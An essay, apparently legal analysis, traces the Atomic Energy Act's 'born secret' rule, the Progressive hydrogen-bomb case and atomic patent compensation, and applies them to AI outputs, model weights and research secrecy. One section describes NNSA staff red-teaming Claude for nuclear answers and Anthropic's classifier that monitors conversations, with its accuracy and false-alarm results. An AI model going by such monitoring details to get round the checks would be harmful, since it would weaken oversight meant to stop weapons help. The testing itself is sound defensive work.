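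In July 1964, AEC staff finally stated the idea plainly in a draft regulation known as Part 26, which extended Restricted Data to information from "any person", even someone who had never worked on a government project. The Justice Department replied in 1965 that it was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to private data or authorized the regulation. It accepted the draft after the AEC agreed to remove references to criminal penalties. When the AEC published the proposal in 1967, the atomic energy committee of the New York City Bar Association objected that Congress had never clearly considered private data in 1946 or 1954, because there had been no significant private research to consider. The commissioners considered another revision in January 1969, but remained unconvinced and never issued it.

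Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the AEC asked four companies with permits for centrifuge research to stop their work, and all four complied.

KMS Industries, a Michigan company, raised the same problem late in 1969. It was using powerful lasers to study controlled fusion, the joining of light atoms to release energy, and hoped to develop a civilian energy source. Some of the research also had potential applications in hydrogen bombs. KMS consulted the AEC, which returned to the no-fund contract, an arrangement from the 1950s. The AEC paid nothing under such a contract, but the company's signature gave the agency a legal basis for controlling the information. Its reliance on a contract suggests that the AEC doubted its power over private data.

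### A student's paper and a laser process

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper on designing an atomic bomb, using only public information. He wanted to show how easily someone else might do the same, and so to argue for stronger safeguards on plutonium. By most accounts, the government treated the paper as classified.

Under the born-secret reading, the paper would have been Restricted Data even if no official had heard of it. Quist notes that a person could create Restricted Data and then be barred from possessing it for lack of a clearance. But Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that no statute forbade mere possession. On their account, Phillips could keep the paper. Whether he committed a crime by showing it to a friend would depend on his intent or on what he had reason to believe, and he plainly did not intend to injure the United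 States.

The government gradually narrowed the rule for private work. Notices issued in 1967 and 1972 set out a compromise for isotope separation. Researchers could work openly on methods other than the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion, the older industrial process, until a method showed "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of fissile material. The Energy Department kept this compromise when it took over the AEC's secrecy powers in 1977. Under a 1998 regulation, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing.

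The first such decision concerned SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary determined that certain privately generated information about it was Restricted Data. By then the procedure looked much like ordinary classification, because a named official had to make a decision. But the statute had not changed, and Quist doubts that it gives officials the discretion that other parts of the 1998 regulation assume.

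### United States v. The Progressive

In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. No magazine refused such a request until nearly thirty years later.

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Sam Day, commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about secrecy in the weapons program. They hoped that people who understood the weapons would debate them more critically, and that this would help disarmament. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, but he had no security clearance. Over six months he read published material, toured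 weapons plants and interviewed employees, with the Energy Department's permission and usually after explaining who he was. He may have picked up some classified information through a leak, but he never had access to classified weapons documents. When a congressman submitted questions about plutonium production for him, the department classified the questions.

Morland concluded that he had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb. A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to publish and, when they refused, sent it to the Energy Department. The editors sent the department the final version themselves. Officials tried to talk them out of printing it and then went to court. The federal judge in Madison withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9, 1979, Warren issued a temporary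 order against publication, remarking that he would "think long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

The government argued that Morland's authorship was irrelevant because the information was "classified at birth". It conceded that a small part of the article's Restricted Data was available in scattered public sources, but said that most was not and that no publication had brought the facts together so fully and accurately. By this reasoning, combining public facts into a correct account could reveal a secret that the separate facts did not. In support, the government cited a ruling on files about the assassination of Martin Luther King, in which a judge held that names the government had deleted did not become public merely because an expert could work out whose they were.

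The magazine replied that the information was already public and that the Act, if it covered such an article, was too broad and too vague to be constitutional. The magazine relied on *United States v. Heine* (1945). Heine had compiled reports for Germany on the American aircraft industry from magazines, catalogues and conversations. An appeals court held that he had not broken the espionage law, because anyone willing to take the trouble could have collected the same facts.

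The courts' hostility to prior restraint also helped the magazine. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In the magazine's case, government lawyers pointed out that the Pentagon Papers were historical, that the hydrogen bomb was a current weapon, and that the 1954 Act expressly allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction.

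Warren decided the matter on written statements and the lawyers' arguments. He did not let either side cross-examine the experts, and he declined a suggestion to appoint a panel of them. Bethe, whose article the AEC had trimmed in 1950, supported the government. Theodore Postol, who worked at the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive the contents of Morland's article from an encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, also disputed the government's technical claims. Morland and the editors refused clearances, which would have bound them to silence. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended the closed sessions, but could not tell their clients what they had heard.

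On March 26 Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He found that the statute was neither vague nor overbroad and that publication could cause the kind of harm Stewart had described. A mistaken ruling for the magazine, he wrote, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government had argued only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting the weapon, or getting it sooner. Because the possible disaster was so large, Warren required little proof of how likely or how near it was.

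To win the injunction, the Secretary of Defense swore that Morland's description of the basic principles was generally correct. Department rules forbade weapons experts to confirm or deny such articles in public, and four Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn in April that the government was giving away what it wanted to hide. The department classified their letter. Any attempt to suppress a private person's deduction has this problem, because readers can infer from a lawsuit that the deduction is worth suppressing.

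In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government explained that it had declassified them by mistake. Warren ruled on June 15 that the mistake did not make their contents public, and he kept the injunction in force. The magazine appealed, and government lawyers then added the argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical data.

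The appeals court never ruled. Chuck Hansen, a California programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing what he had deduced from public sources, and sent copies to newspapers. The department obtained an order stopping *The Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley, from printing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on September 16, 1979. The government then dropped both cases as moot, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

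The final settlement came in September 1980. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the court released about 95 percent of the secret case file, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

### The unsettled constitutional question

Warren's decision is a weak precedent. It was a trial judge's preliminary ruling that no higher court reviewed, and Warren did not directly discuss the born-secret idea, though his ruling makes little sense without it. It remains an open question whether Congress meant the definition to cover people with no connection to the government, and whether the First Amendment allows it.

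The strongest case for the rule concerns weapons. Alexander Bickel, the constitutional scholar who argued for *The New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case, had said he would allow prior restraint for the hydrogen bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret. An appeals court had also held, in *Knopf v. Colby* (1975), that a leak alone does not make classified information public, since readers give more weight to an official's confirmation than to rumor.

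These arguments are harder to apply to the whole statute, which also covers power reactors, where the harm from an article is far less direct. They also do not address a writer who never had any secrets to leak. Morland, in the *Cardozo Law Review* (2005), described the doctrine as the only area of American law in which discussing information that is already public is illegal, and many analysts expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. Floyd Abrams, a leading press lawyer, proposed a narrower remedy to Congress in 1980, an exemption for anything the public already knew, whether or not an official had released it. That would have protected parts of Morland's article, but a court would still have had to decide whether a new combination of known facts was itself known.

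At the same hearings, the Energy Department said the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism", since the department had won court orders in both cases. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the Act had not suppressed the information. He asked Eric Fygi, a department lawyer, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself, and Fygi answered that this "may very well be true".

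## Applying born-secret rules to AI models and AI research

The 1954 Act's definition of Restricted Data is still in force and covers nuclear facts whether or not a human writes them down, so a chatbot's answer about bomb design may already fall under it. Whether Congress could write a similar rule for AI research is a separate question, because that rule would cover methods of building AI, most of which have nothing to do with weapons.

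### Nuclear secrets in a model's output

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, makes the fullest argument that atomic secrecy law reaches AI. It starts from the born-secret reading of the statute and the *Progressive* case, in which the government won an injunction by arguing that Howard Morland's article combined public facts into something new. A language model can do the same, because it learns from vast amounts of public text and combines what it has learned when it answers. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model's instructions for a bomb could well be Restricted Data even if every fact in them was public, and they see a high chance of liability. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer they suspected, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block a release.

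A model has probably been trained on few secret documents that it could repeat. In *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy Research* (2025), researchers questioned ChatGPT about an open-source program for simulating neutrons. They expected worse answers about export-controlled programs, because the model had less text on them to learn from, and they avoided sensitive topics. If a model does produce Restricted Data, it will most likely do so by deduction, as Morland did. The prediction of a "high chance" seems too strong, because it rests on one trial judge's preliminary order.

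The Energy Department's procedure also works poorly for chatbots. The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary must personally classify private information, which was workable for a single laser process but is not for a popular chatbot that answers millions of questions a day. The department could issue one decision for a whole subject, but the developer would then have to know which answers fell within it. Models also make mistakes, and a developer without cleared staff often cannot tell a working design from a plausible wrong one.

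### Open weights and filtered models

Zhang and Henderson treat open-weight models more strictly than closed ones. They suggest that if the public can extract nuclear secrets from published weights, the model, or perhaps only the weights that hold the secrets, may be born secret from the moment training encoded the information. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what the model produces, so perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

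Distinguishing between open and closed models is an odd reading of the definition, which depends on what the data are about, not whether anyone can access them. A weapons report in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. By the same logic, a closed model's weights would be Restricted Data too, and the company's engineers would be handling them without clearances. The distinction makes more sense for the crime of disclosure, because publishing the weights discloses everything in them, while a company that keeps them private and has working filters may disclose nothing.

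Zhang and Henderson admit that filters do not always work, so the difference is one of degree. No one can reliably pick out the weights that hold a given fact, because training spreads information across many of them. The government would therefore have to treat the whole file of weights as secret or none of it. If it made the file secret after a release, it could not recall the copies.

### What the developer must know

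A prosecution for disclosure would depend on the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson think that Judge Warren, in the *Progressive* case, inferred from the danger of the information itself that the magazine had reason to expect harm. They apply this reasoning to AI companies that have warned the public about their own products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to serious risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A court might take such a statement as proof that the company had reason to believe its model could do harm.

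A company's public warnings about weapons are weaker evidence of guilt than they may seem. Warren was deciding whether to grant an injunction, while a prosecutor would have to prove the required state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. A general warning also doesn't show that the company knew a particular answer contained Restricted Data. A letter from the Energy Department identifying the answer would be much better evidence. If courts did treat public warnings as evidence of guilt, a company that tested its models and published the results would run a greater legal risk than one that never tested them.

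Prosecutors have seldom used the disclosure provisions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American whom the FBI arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but the government charged him with espionage rather than under those provisions.

### State AI laws

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have overridden part of the bill through field preemption, which bars states from legislating on a subject that Congress has taken over entirely. They say the Atomic Energy Act lacks a savings clause, a provision that preserves state law.

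Section 274 of the Act, which Congress added in 1959, leaves states free to regulate nuclear activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not bar punitive damages under state law against the operator of a plutonium plant. A state could therefore probably make an AI developer pay damages for harm, but it would have a weaker case for deciding which nuclear facts people may publish. The Act does not cover chemical or biological weapons, so it would have left most of SB 1047 unaffected.

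Congressional Republicans have wanted to override much more state law. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it was later dropped from the bill, and supporters tried again that November. The same month, de La Bruyère (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cited the 1954 Act's single federal regulator as a lesson for AI. But Congress created that regulator by statute, and the born-secret rule could not serve the same purpose for AI in general.

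### Nuclear testing by the government and Anthropic

In practice, the government has dealt with nuclear risks from chatbots by cooperating with a developer. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, began working with Anthropic in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the purpose was to find ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers from the models in a secure environment.

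The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish questions about building weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. The company wrote artificial conversations to test it, because it did not want to share users' real ones and the NNSA could not share its secrets. It wrote more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

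In results that Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all conversations correctly. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test conversations were concerning. If the test had 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still flag none of those 80 about one time in eleven.

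False alarms matter because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were a real problem, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about a hundred false alarms for every real case. Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

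The company published these results itself and did not report how many real threats the classifier had missed. Still, the arrangement avoids a problem that the born-secret rule creates, because a company can block Restricted Data without seeing them. The arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic offered the method to other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot make users run the classifier.

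Government testing for other dangers has since become more secretive. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Techdirt describes a voluntary scheme in which developers submit models up to 30 days before release and officials measure their hacking abilities against classified benchmarks. The secrecy here applies to the government's tests. Open models, which worry Zhang and Henderson most, are reportedly exempt from them.

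### Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

The best-known claim that officials have considered classifying AI research comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz described a conversation with Biden administration officials (Fortune, 2024). They said they had argued that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, who said he was quoting verbatim, the officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that they could again "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

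TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024 and reports that they played a key role in Andreessen's decision to endorse Donald Trump. According to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the pair said they had met the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. That does not establish who made the remark. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed Andreessen's description of the administration's AI meetings. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, endorsed it in March 2026 with the single word "True", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. Sacks had not served in the Biden administration, so his endorsement adds little evidence. The story depends on the memory of two investors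 with a financial interest in the policy.

The comparison between AI and nuclear research overstates the secrecy of the nuclear era, since the AEC released much of physics and mathematics in 1948.

### The authority to classify AI research

No existing statute lets an agency classify private AI research in general. Mark and Scher think courts would require one under the major questions doctrine, which calls for Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Even over finished models, the government's authority is limited. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the government had no specific power to block a release. According to Tech Policy Press, the administration used an export ban to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* reports that the restriction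 on one of them, Claude Fable, at first covered only non-Americans, but Anthropic saw no way to comply except to block it for everyone.

Mark and Scher propose that Congress let agencies classify certain kinds of AI research, including research outside government, with penalties for disclosure like those for other secrets. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as precedent. They also worry about the speed of rulemaking. A major federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and another 90 days in final review, or seven to eight months in all. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves in about that time.

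Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps. A born-secret definition would also avoid much of the delay, because it would cover each new discovery automatically. But it would have to be broad to do that, and a broader definition is harder to defend under the First Amendment.

### Code as speech

Courts have considered whether the government can require a license to publish software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a license to publish it online. A district court held in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 and found the licensing rules an unconstitutional prior restraint. It then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, because the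 government loosened the rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function, even though the program was partly speech.

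From these cases Mark and Scher predict that the First Amendment protects the algorithms used to train models but not the weights. Engineers write training code in readable text, discuss it and teach it. Weights can be trillions of numbers, which nobody debates one by one, and they instruct a machine, much like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The Bernstein court expressed no opinion on object code, since Snuffle did not involve any, although Mark and Scher say it refused to protect it. Their prediction about weights is plausible, but the law is unsettled. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court may struggle to separate what the model does from what it expresses.

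They expect courts to protect a model's outputs as the speech of the person using it. A rule against answers on a particular subject would then have to be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling interest. The government can sometimes meet that test, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even legal training. A narrow rule about bomb instructions would have a fair chance of being upheld.

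A rule that kept AI research secret would face a stricter test. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, which would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test of direct and immediate harm. In 1979 the government could point to the hydrogen bomb's proven destructive power, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had demonstrated nothing comparable. Evidence that a model is dangerous would only partly meet the test, because a paper on a cheaper training method does no damage until someone finds the chips and data, trains a model and misuses it. Judge Warren accepted a similarly indirect path to harm because he thought the possible disaster was so large, but the government would need the Supreme Court to agree with him. Mark and Scher think licensing finished models would be easier to defend if the standards were clear, decisions were prompt, courts could review them, and the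 government had to justify any refusal.

### What was already public

Most of the secrets the government was trying to keep in 1946 had never been public. Physicists everywhere knew about fission, but the production methods and bomb designs were developed within the Manhattan Project. Quist adds that the leading academic scientists had worked on the project during the war, so peacetime controls seemed less strange to them than they would have before it.

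Keeping a single measurement secret could also matter. Mark and Scher recount how American physicists withheld a 1940 result showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

AI research starts from a much more open position. Google's researchers openly published the transformer in 2017. Companies now publish less about their best models, but the knowledge is already widespread. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that between thousands and tens of millions of people do work that bears on frontier AI, with tens of thousands as a reasonable guess. Many of them work in China. The Economist reported in 2026 that the best Chinese models were months behind the American ones and that most were open-weight. An American secrecy law would not bind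 the Chinese developers.

Experiments are hard to detect as well. Scher cites a finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity to develop. Eight such chips could perform 10^21 operations in about a day and a half at full theoretical speed. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Scher guesses that a ban under an international agreement with criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative.

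### Papers, algorithms and weights

A secrecy law cannot usefully restrict research that has already been published. An AI law that copied the 1946 Act's definition of restricted data could make a university lecture on transformers an illegal disclosure. It would punish teachers for sharing knowledge that others would still have.

Unpublished training methods are a better target, because companies already want to keep them from competitors. But Scher points out that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge, which makes it hard to secure. An engineer can carry it to a new job in her head. Scher suggests that organizations doing the riskiest work submit results for review before publishing them, and cites the Atomic Energy Act as one precedent. A company that wanted government money or computing power might accept such a review by contract, as KMS Industries did for its laser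 fusion research. A contract would avoid much of the constitutional difficulty, but it would not bind a company that refused to sign.

Model weights are best suited to control because they are useful only as a complete copy, nobody can memorize them, and they have the weakest claim to be speech. A duty to guard them would not restrict developers who already meant to keep them private, so the hard case is a developer who wants to publish. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, considered requiring official approval before weights could be published. Supporters argued that this would make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data and harder for hostile countries to build on American work. The agency recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting open weights at that time.

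## Atomic patents, compensation, and what the owners of AI companies would be owed

Section 10 of the 1946 Act controlled who could know about an atomic invention, and section 11 dealt with who owned it. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a fixed period, in return for publishing how it works. A patent holder could have demanded royalties from the AEC on the plutonium made at Hanford, and publication would have revealed to other countries how to make it. Congress took most of these rights away and set up a board to decide what the owners should receive.

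### What inventors lost

How much an inventor lost depended on what the invention did. The Act banned patents on inventions useful solely for making fissile material or for atomic weapons, such as a chemical process for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and revoked any that already existed. Many inventions also had ordinary uses. An engineer who patented a new pump could still collect royalties from an oil refinery, but she could not enforce her patent against an enrichment plant or anyone doing atomic research.

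For civilian atomic energy, Congress chose compulsory licenses. The AEC had to declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was essential to using atomic energy and licensing it served the Act's purposes. The AEC and any company with a license for a civilian use could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, which the AEC set if the two sides could not agree. The owner could not refuse, and no court could order the licensee to stop using the invention.

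The AEC could also buy or seize any invention in the field, and the Commissioner of Patents had to alert it to relevant applications. Anyone who made an invention useful for producing fissile material or for weapons had to send the AEC a complete description within 60 days, unless they filed a patent application in that time. The 60 days began when the inventor finished the work or first had reason to think it had such a use, whichever came later. This duty applied even to people with no connection to the government.

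Patent lawyers and manufacturers attacked these provisions. The chairman of the House Patents Committee called the proposal "the end of the patent system", according to *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006), a history of the best-known claim under the Act.

### Secret patents during the war

By 1946 the government already owned most of the important atomic patents. Vannevar Bush's wartime research office adopted a policy in 1942 that let the government decide who owned any invention made under its atomic contracts. Picker (2014) quotes Secretary of War Henry Stimson as saying that scientific and industrial staff had to assign "their entire rights" in the field to their governments.

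Los Alamos had its own patent office from July 1943. Captain Ralph Carlisle Smith, who ran it, told scientists to keep workbooks that could serve as evidence in court, and anyone who left had to declare that they had no unrecorded inventions. His office handled about 500 patent cases. Eighteen of them covered inventions by Enrico Fermi, who assigned them to the government for a token dollar. The U.S. Patent Office accepted the sensitive applications but issued no patent until the AEC declassified the subject. In May 1955 the AEC sent Leo Szilard a copy of a reactor patent that named him and Fermi as inventors, which the Patent Office had recently issued after declassification.

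Alex Wellerstein argues in *Patenting the bomb* that the policy of patenting atomic inventions was an improvised attempt to control the bomb by law. He told WVIA (2008), a public broadcaster, that its aim was a "patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". An enemy would hardly have respected the patents, but the Manhattan Project's managers worried that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used their inventions, or that an outsider might file first.

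The policy did not cover inventions that scientists had made before they joined the project. Szilard had filed patents on the nuclear chain reaction, and on December 4, 1942, two days after Fermi's first reactor ran in Chicago, a military administrator asked him to file another. Szilard first wanted to know how the government would treat work he had done without its money. He settled in 1943 for $15,417.60, which covered inventions made before November 1940. According to a biographer whom Turchetti cites, Szilard limited the payment to his expenses and a token dollar, and insisted that the chain-reaction patent itself was worth much more. When he later tried to reopen the matter, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission refused, pointing out that the negotiations had been long and that he had his own lawyer.

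### The Patent Compensation Board

The AEC appointed a Patent Compensation Board of at least two of its own employees to hear claims. In *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1951), the D.C. Circuit distinguished between the kinds of payment a claimant could request.

| Payment | Who could claim it | Where a dissatisfied claimant could go |
|---|---|---|
| Just compensation | The owner of a patent that the Act revoked wholly or partly, or of an invention or patent that the AEC took | The Court of Claims or a federal district court |
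| Royalty | The owner of a patent under compulsory license | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Award | An inventor who had no patent rights to lose and had reported the invention | The same appeals court |

The Act required the government to pay just compensation and royalties, but it provided only that the AEC "may grant" an award, so an inventor who had never held a patent depended on the AEC's discretion.

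In setting each kind of payment, the Board considered any defense that would work in an ordinary patent lawsuit, how much federally financed research had contributed to the invention, and how useful, new and important the invention was. It could also consider what the owner had spent. For compensation and awards, it had to consider how much the invention had actually been used.

Under Section 13, if an owner refused the AEC's offer as too low, the AEC paid half of it, and the owner could sue for whatever further sum would make the total just. An owner who refused $100,000, for example, immediately received $50,000. Owners with little money therefore had a reason to accept a poor offer.

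The Fletchers, a couple who represented themselves, had claimed all three payments. Their patents covered communication circuits and a method of producing ornamental effects in light fixtures. They alleged that the government and its contractors were using their inventions at about 136 institutions. The AEC found that the inventions had no use in making fissile material or weapons and that it had never used them, and the court agreed.

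### Fermi's slow neutrons

In October 1934 Fermi's group in Rome placed paraffin wax between a neutron source and a target, and the target became far more radioactive. The hydrogen in the wax had slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to react with nuclei. The group applied for patents within days. The American patent, issued in July 1940, covered slowing neutrons in several elements, including carbon, according to *Enrico Fermi*, an archived page on his patents. Fermi used graphite, a form of carbon, to slow the neutrons in the first reactor. The patent thus described a step that plutonium production depended on.

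Gabriello Giannini, a New York businessman and former student of Fermi's, marketed the patent in return for a share of the proceeds. During the war the Espionage Act barred Fermi and his colleague Emilio Segrè from telling Giannini why it had become so valuable, and he found out after Hiroshima. In October 1945 Bush agreed on a price of about $900,000, but the two sides never completed the sale. In June 1946 the inventors offered to accept $450,000. Congress then passed the 1946 Act, and the AEC did not issue rules for claims until June 1948.

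Giannini's company filed its claim that October. It asked for $1 million for the rights the Act had revoked, plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired in 1957, or $1.9 million in all. Bennett Boskey, an AEC lawyer, denied that slow neutrons were essential to making fissile material. He also argued that the 1947 peace treaty barred claims by the inventors who were still Italian citizens. Fermi, he said, could not pursue a claim against the government while he served on the AEC's General Advisory Committee. The Justice Department found no crime but agreed there was a conflict of interest, and it thought the conflict invalidated the other inventors' claims too. Congress then passed a bill that let committee members sue over patents.

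In August 1950 Giannini and his lawyer tried to force a settlement by suing in the Court of Claims for $10 million. Fermi objected that such a figure, even as a bargaining point, would turn the public against them. Bruno Pontecorvo, one of the inventors, was working at Britain's Harwell nuclear laboratory, where Klaus Fuchs had worked until his arrest for spying earlier that year. Pontecorvo had told his employers that he had Communist relatives. He read about the lawsuit while on holiday in Italy and fled to the Soviet Union less than a month after Giannini filed it. Turchetti suggests that the publicity helped frighten him, which is plausible, though Fuchs's arrest had already given him reason to worry.

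Giannini withdrew the lawsuit and for a time abandoned the claim. AEC managers advised Segrè to settle for much less than the inventors had first wanted. In November 1952 the AEC signaled that it would pay $300,000, and it paid the next summer. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reported that the money covered both the partial revocation of the patent and its use by the Manhattan Project and the AEC. Turchetti's account implies eight equal shares of $37,500, seven for members of the Rome group and one for Giannini's company. Each share came to around $28,000 after taxes. Pontecorvo's went back to the AEC.

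The inventors received a third of what Bush had agreed to pay eight years earlier. The Board's factors don't explain the lower amount well, since the discovery was important, the government used it heavily, and no American agency had financed the work in Rome. A better explanation is that the AEC could wait, because it was already using the process, the patent was running out, and much of the evidence was secret. Boskey himself noted that secrecy hurt the applicant more than the government, because the AEC's lawyers could see the relevant documents and the applicant could not.

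### Hobbs's valves and the total bill

James Hobbs, a mechanical engineer, fared better in court. In September 1943 he became a part-time consultant to Kellex, the company building a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and refused to sign away his patent rights. He designed two valves that the AEC later used throughout its plants, and applied for compensation in 1956. The Board dismissed his claim, reasoning that the government already had a shop right, the free license an employer gets when an employee invents something with the employer's time and tools, and that federal money had paid for all the work.

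The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in *James C. Hobbs, Petitioner, v. United States of America* (1967). It held that the Act let the government use a patent for free and also destroyed the owner's right to license the invention to private companies for the same purpose. If the Act took a right of any value, the government owed some compensation. Federal funding and a shop right could reduce the payment but could not by themselves eliminate it. Only proof that the inventor had never had any rights, for example because the invention was unpatentable, could do that. The court also doubted that a contractor's employee could give the government a shop right, and it sent the case back to the Board.

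The electrical company Philips, which held European rights to Fermi's process, asked the AEC for about $20 million and received nothing. The Act set no deadline for claims, and in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1963) the D.C. Circuit had to consider whether Philips had waited too long.

*Incentives & Awards*, a government history from about 1976, counts 38 cases before the Board and 29 decisions. It reports that the government settled the four major claims for less than $1 million in total, although they concerned reactors and enriched uranium worth billions. Half the cases took more than three years and four months, and one took 18 years. Turchetti counts only two successful claims and a total of $700,000. By either count, the government paid little, largely because scientists and contractors had already assigned their wartime inventions, so the Board had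 only a few older or disputed patents to price.

The 1954 Act restored some of the patent rights that inventors had lost under the 1946 Act. It limited the outright ban to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, so companies could patent reactors and enrichment methods again, and it let inventors file late applications for work the earlier law had shut out. It also dropped the rule that nobody could enforce a patent against atomic research. Congress feared that the few contractors with access to secret information would dominate the industry, so it kept compulsory licensing and gave the government title to inventions made under AEC contracts unless the AEC waived it. The reporting duty also expanded. According to the text that WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, publishes, it now covers anything useful in producing or using fissile material or atomic energy. The current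 law on GovInfo, the government's online publisher, still lists federal funding among the factors that determine payment.

### Trade secrets and model weights

A copy of section 11 for AI would cancel rights that matter little to the companies. Google holds an American patent on the transformer, yet its rivals build on the design. Software patents have also been easier to challenge since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court invalidated patents on a computerized financial method. A developer who patents a training technique must publish it, and would struggle to prove that a competitor was using it in a private data center. Developers therefore rely on secrecy. Most of an AI company's value comes from its unpublished methods and weights, its staff, its customers and its contracts for compute.

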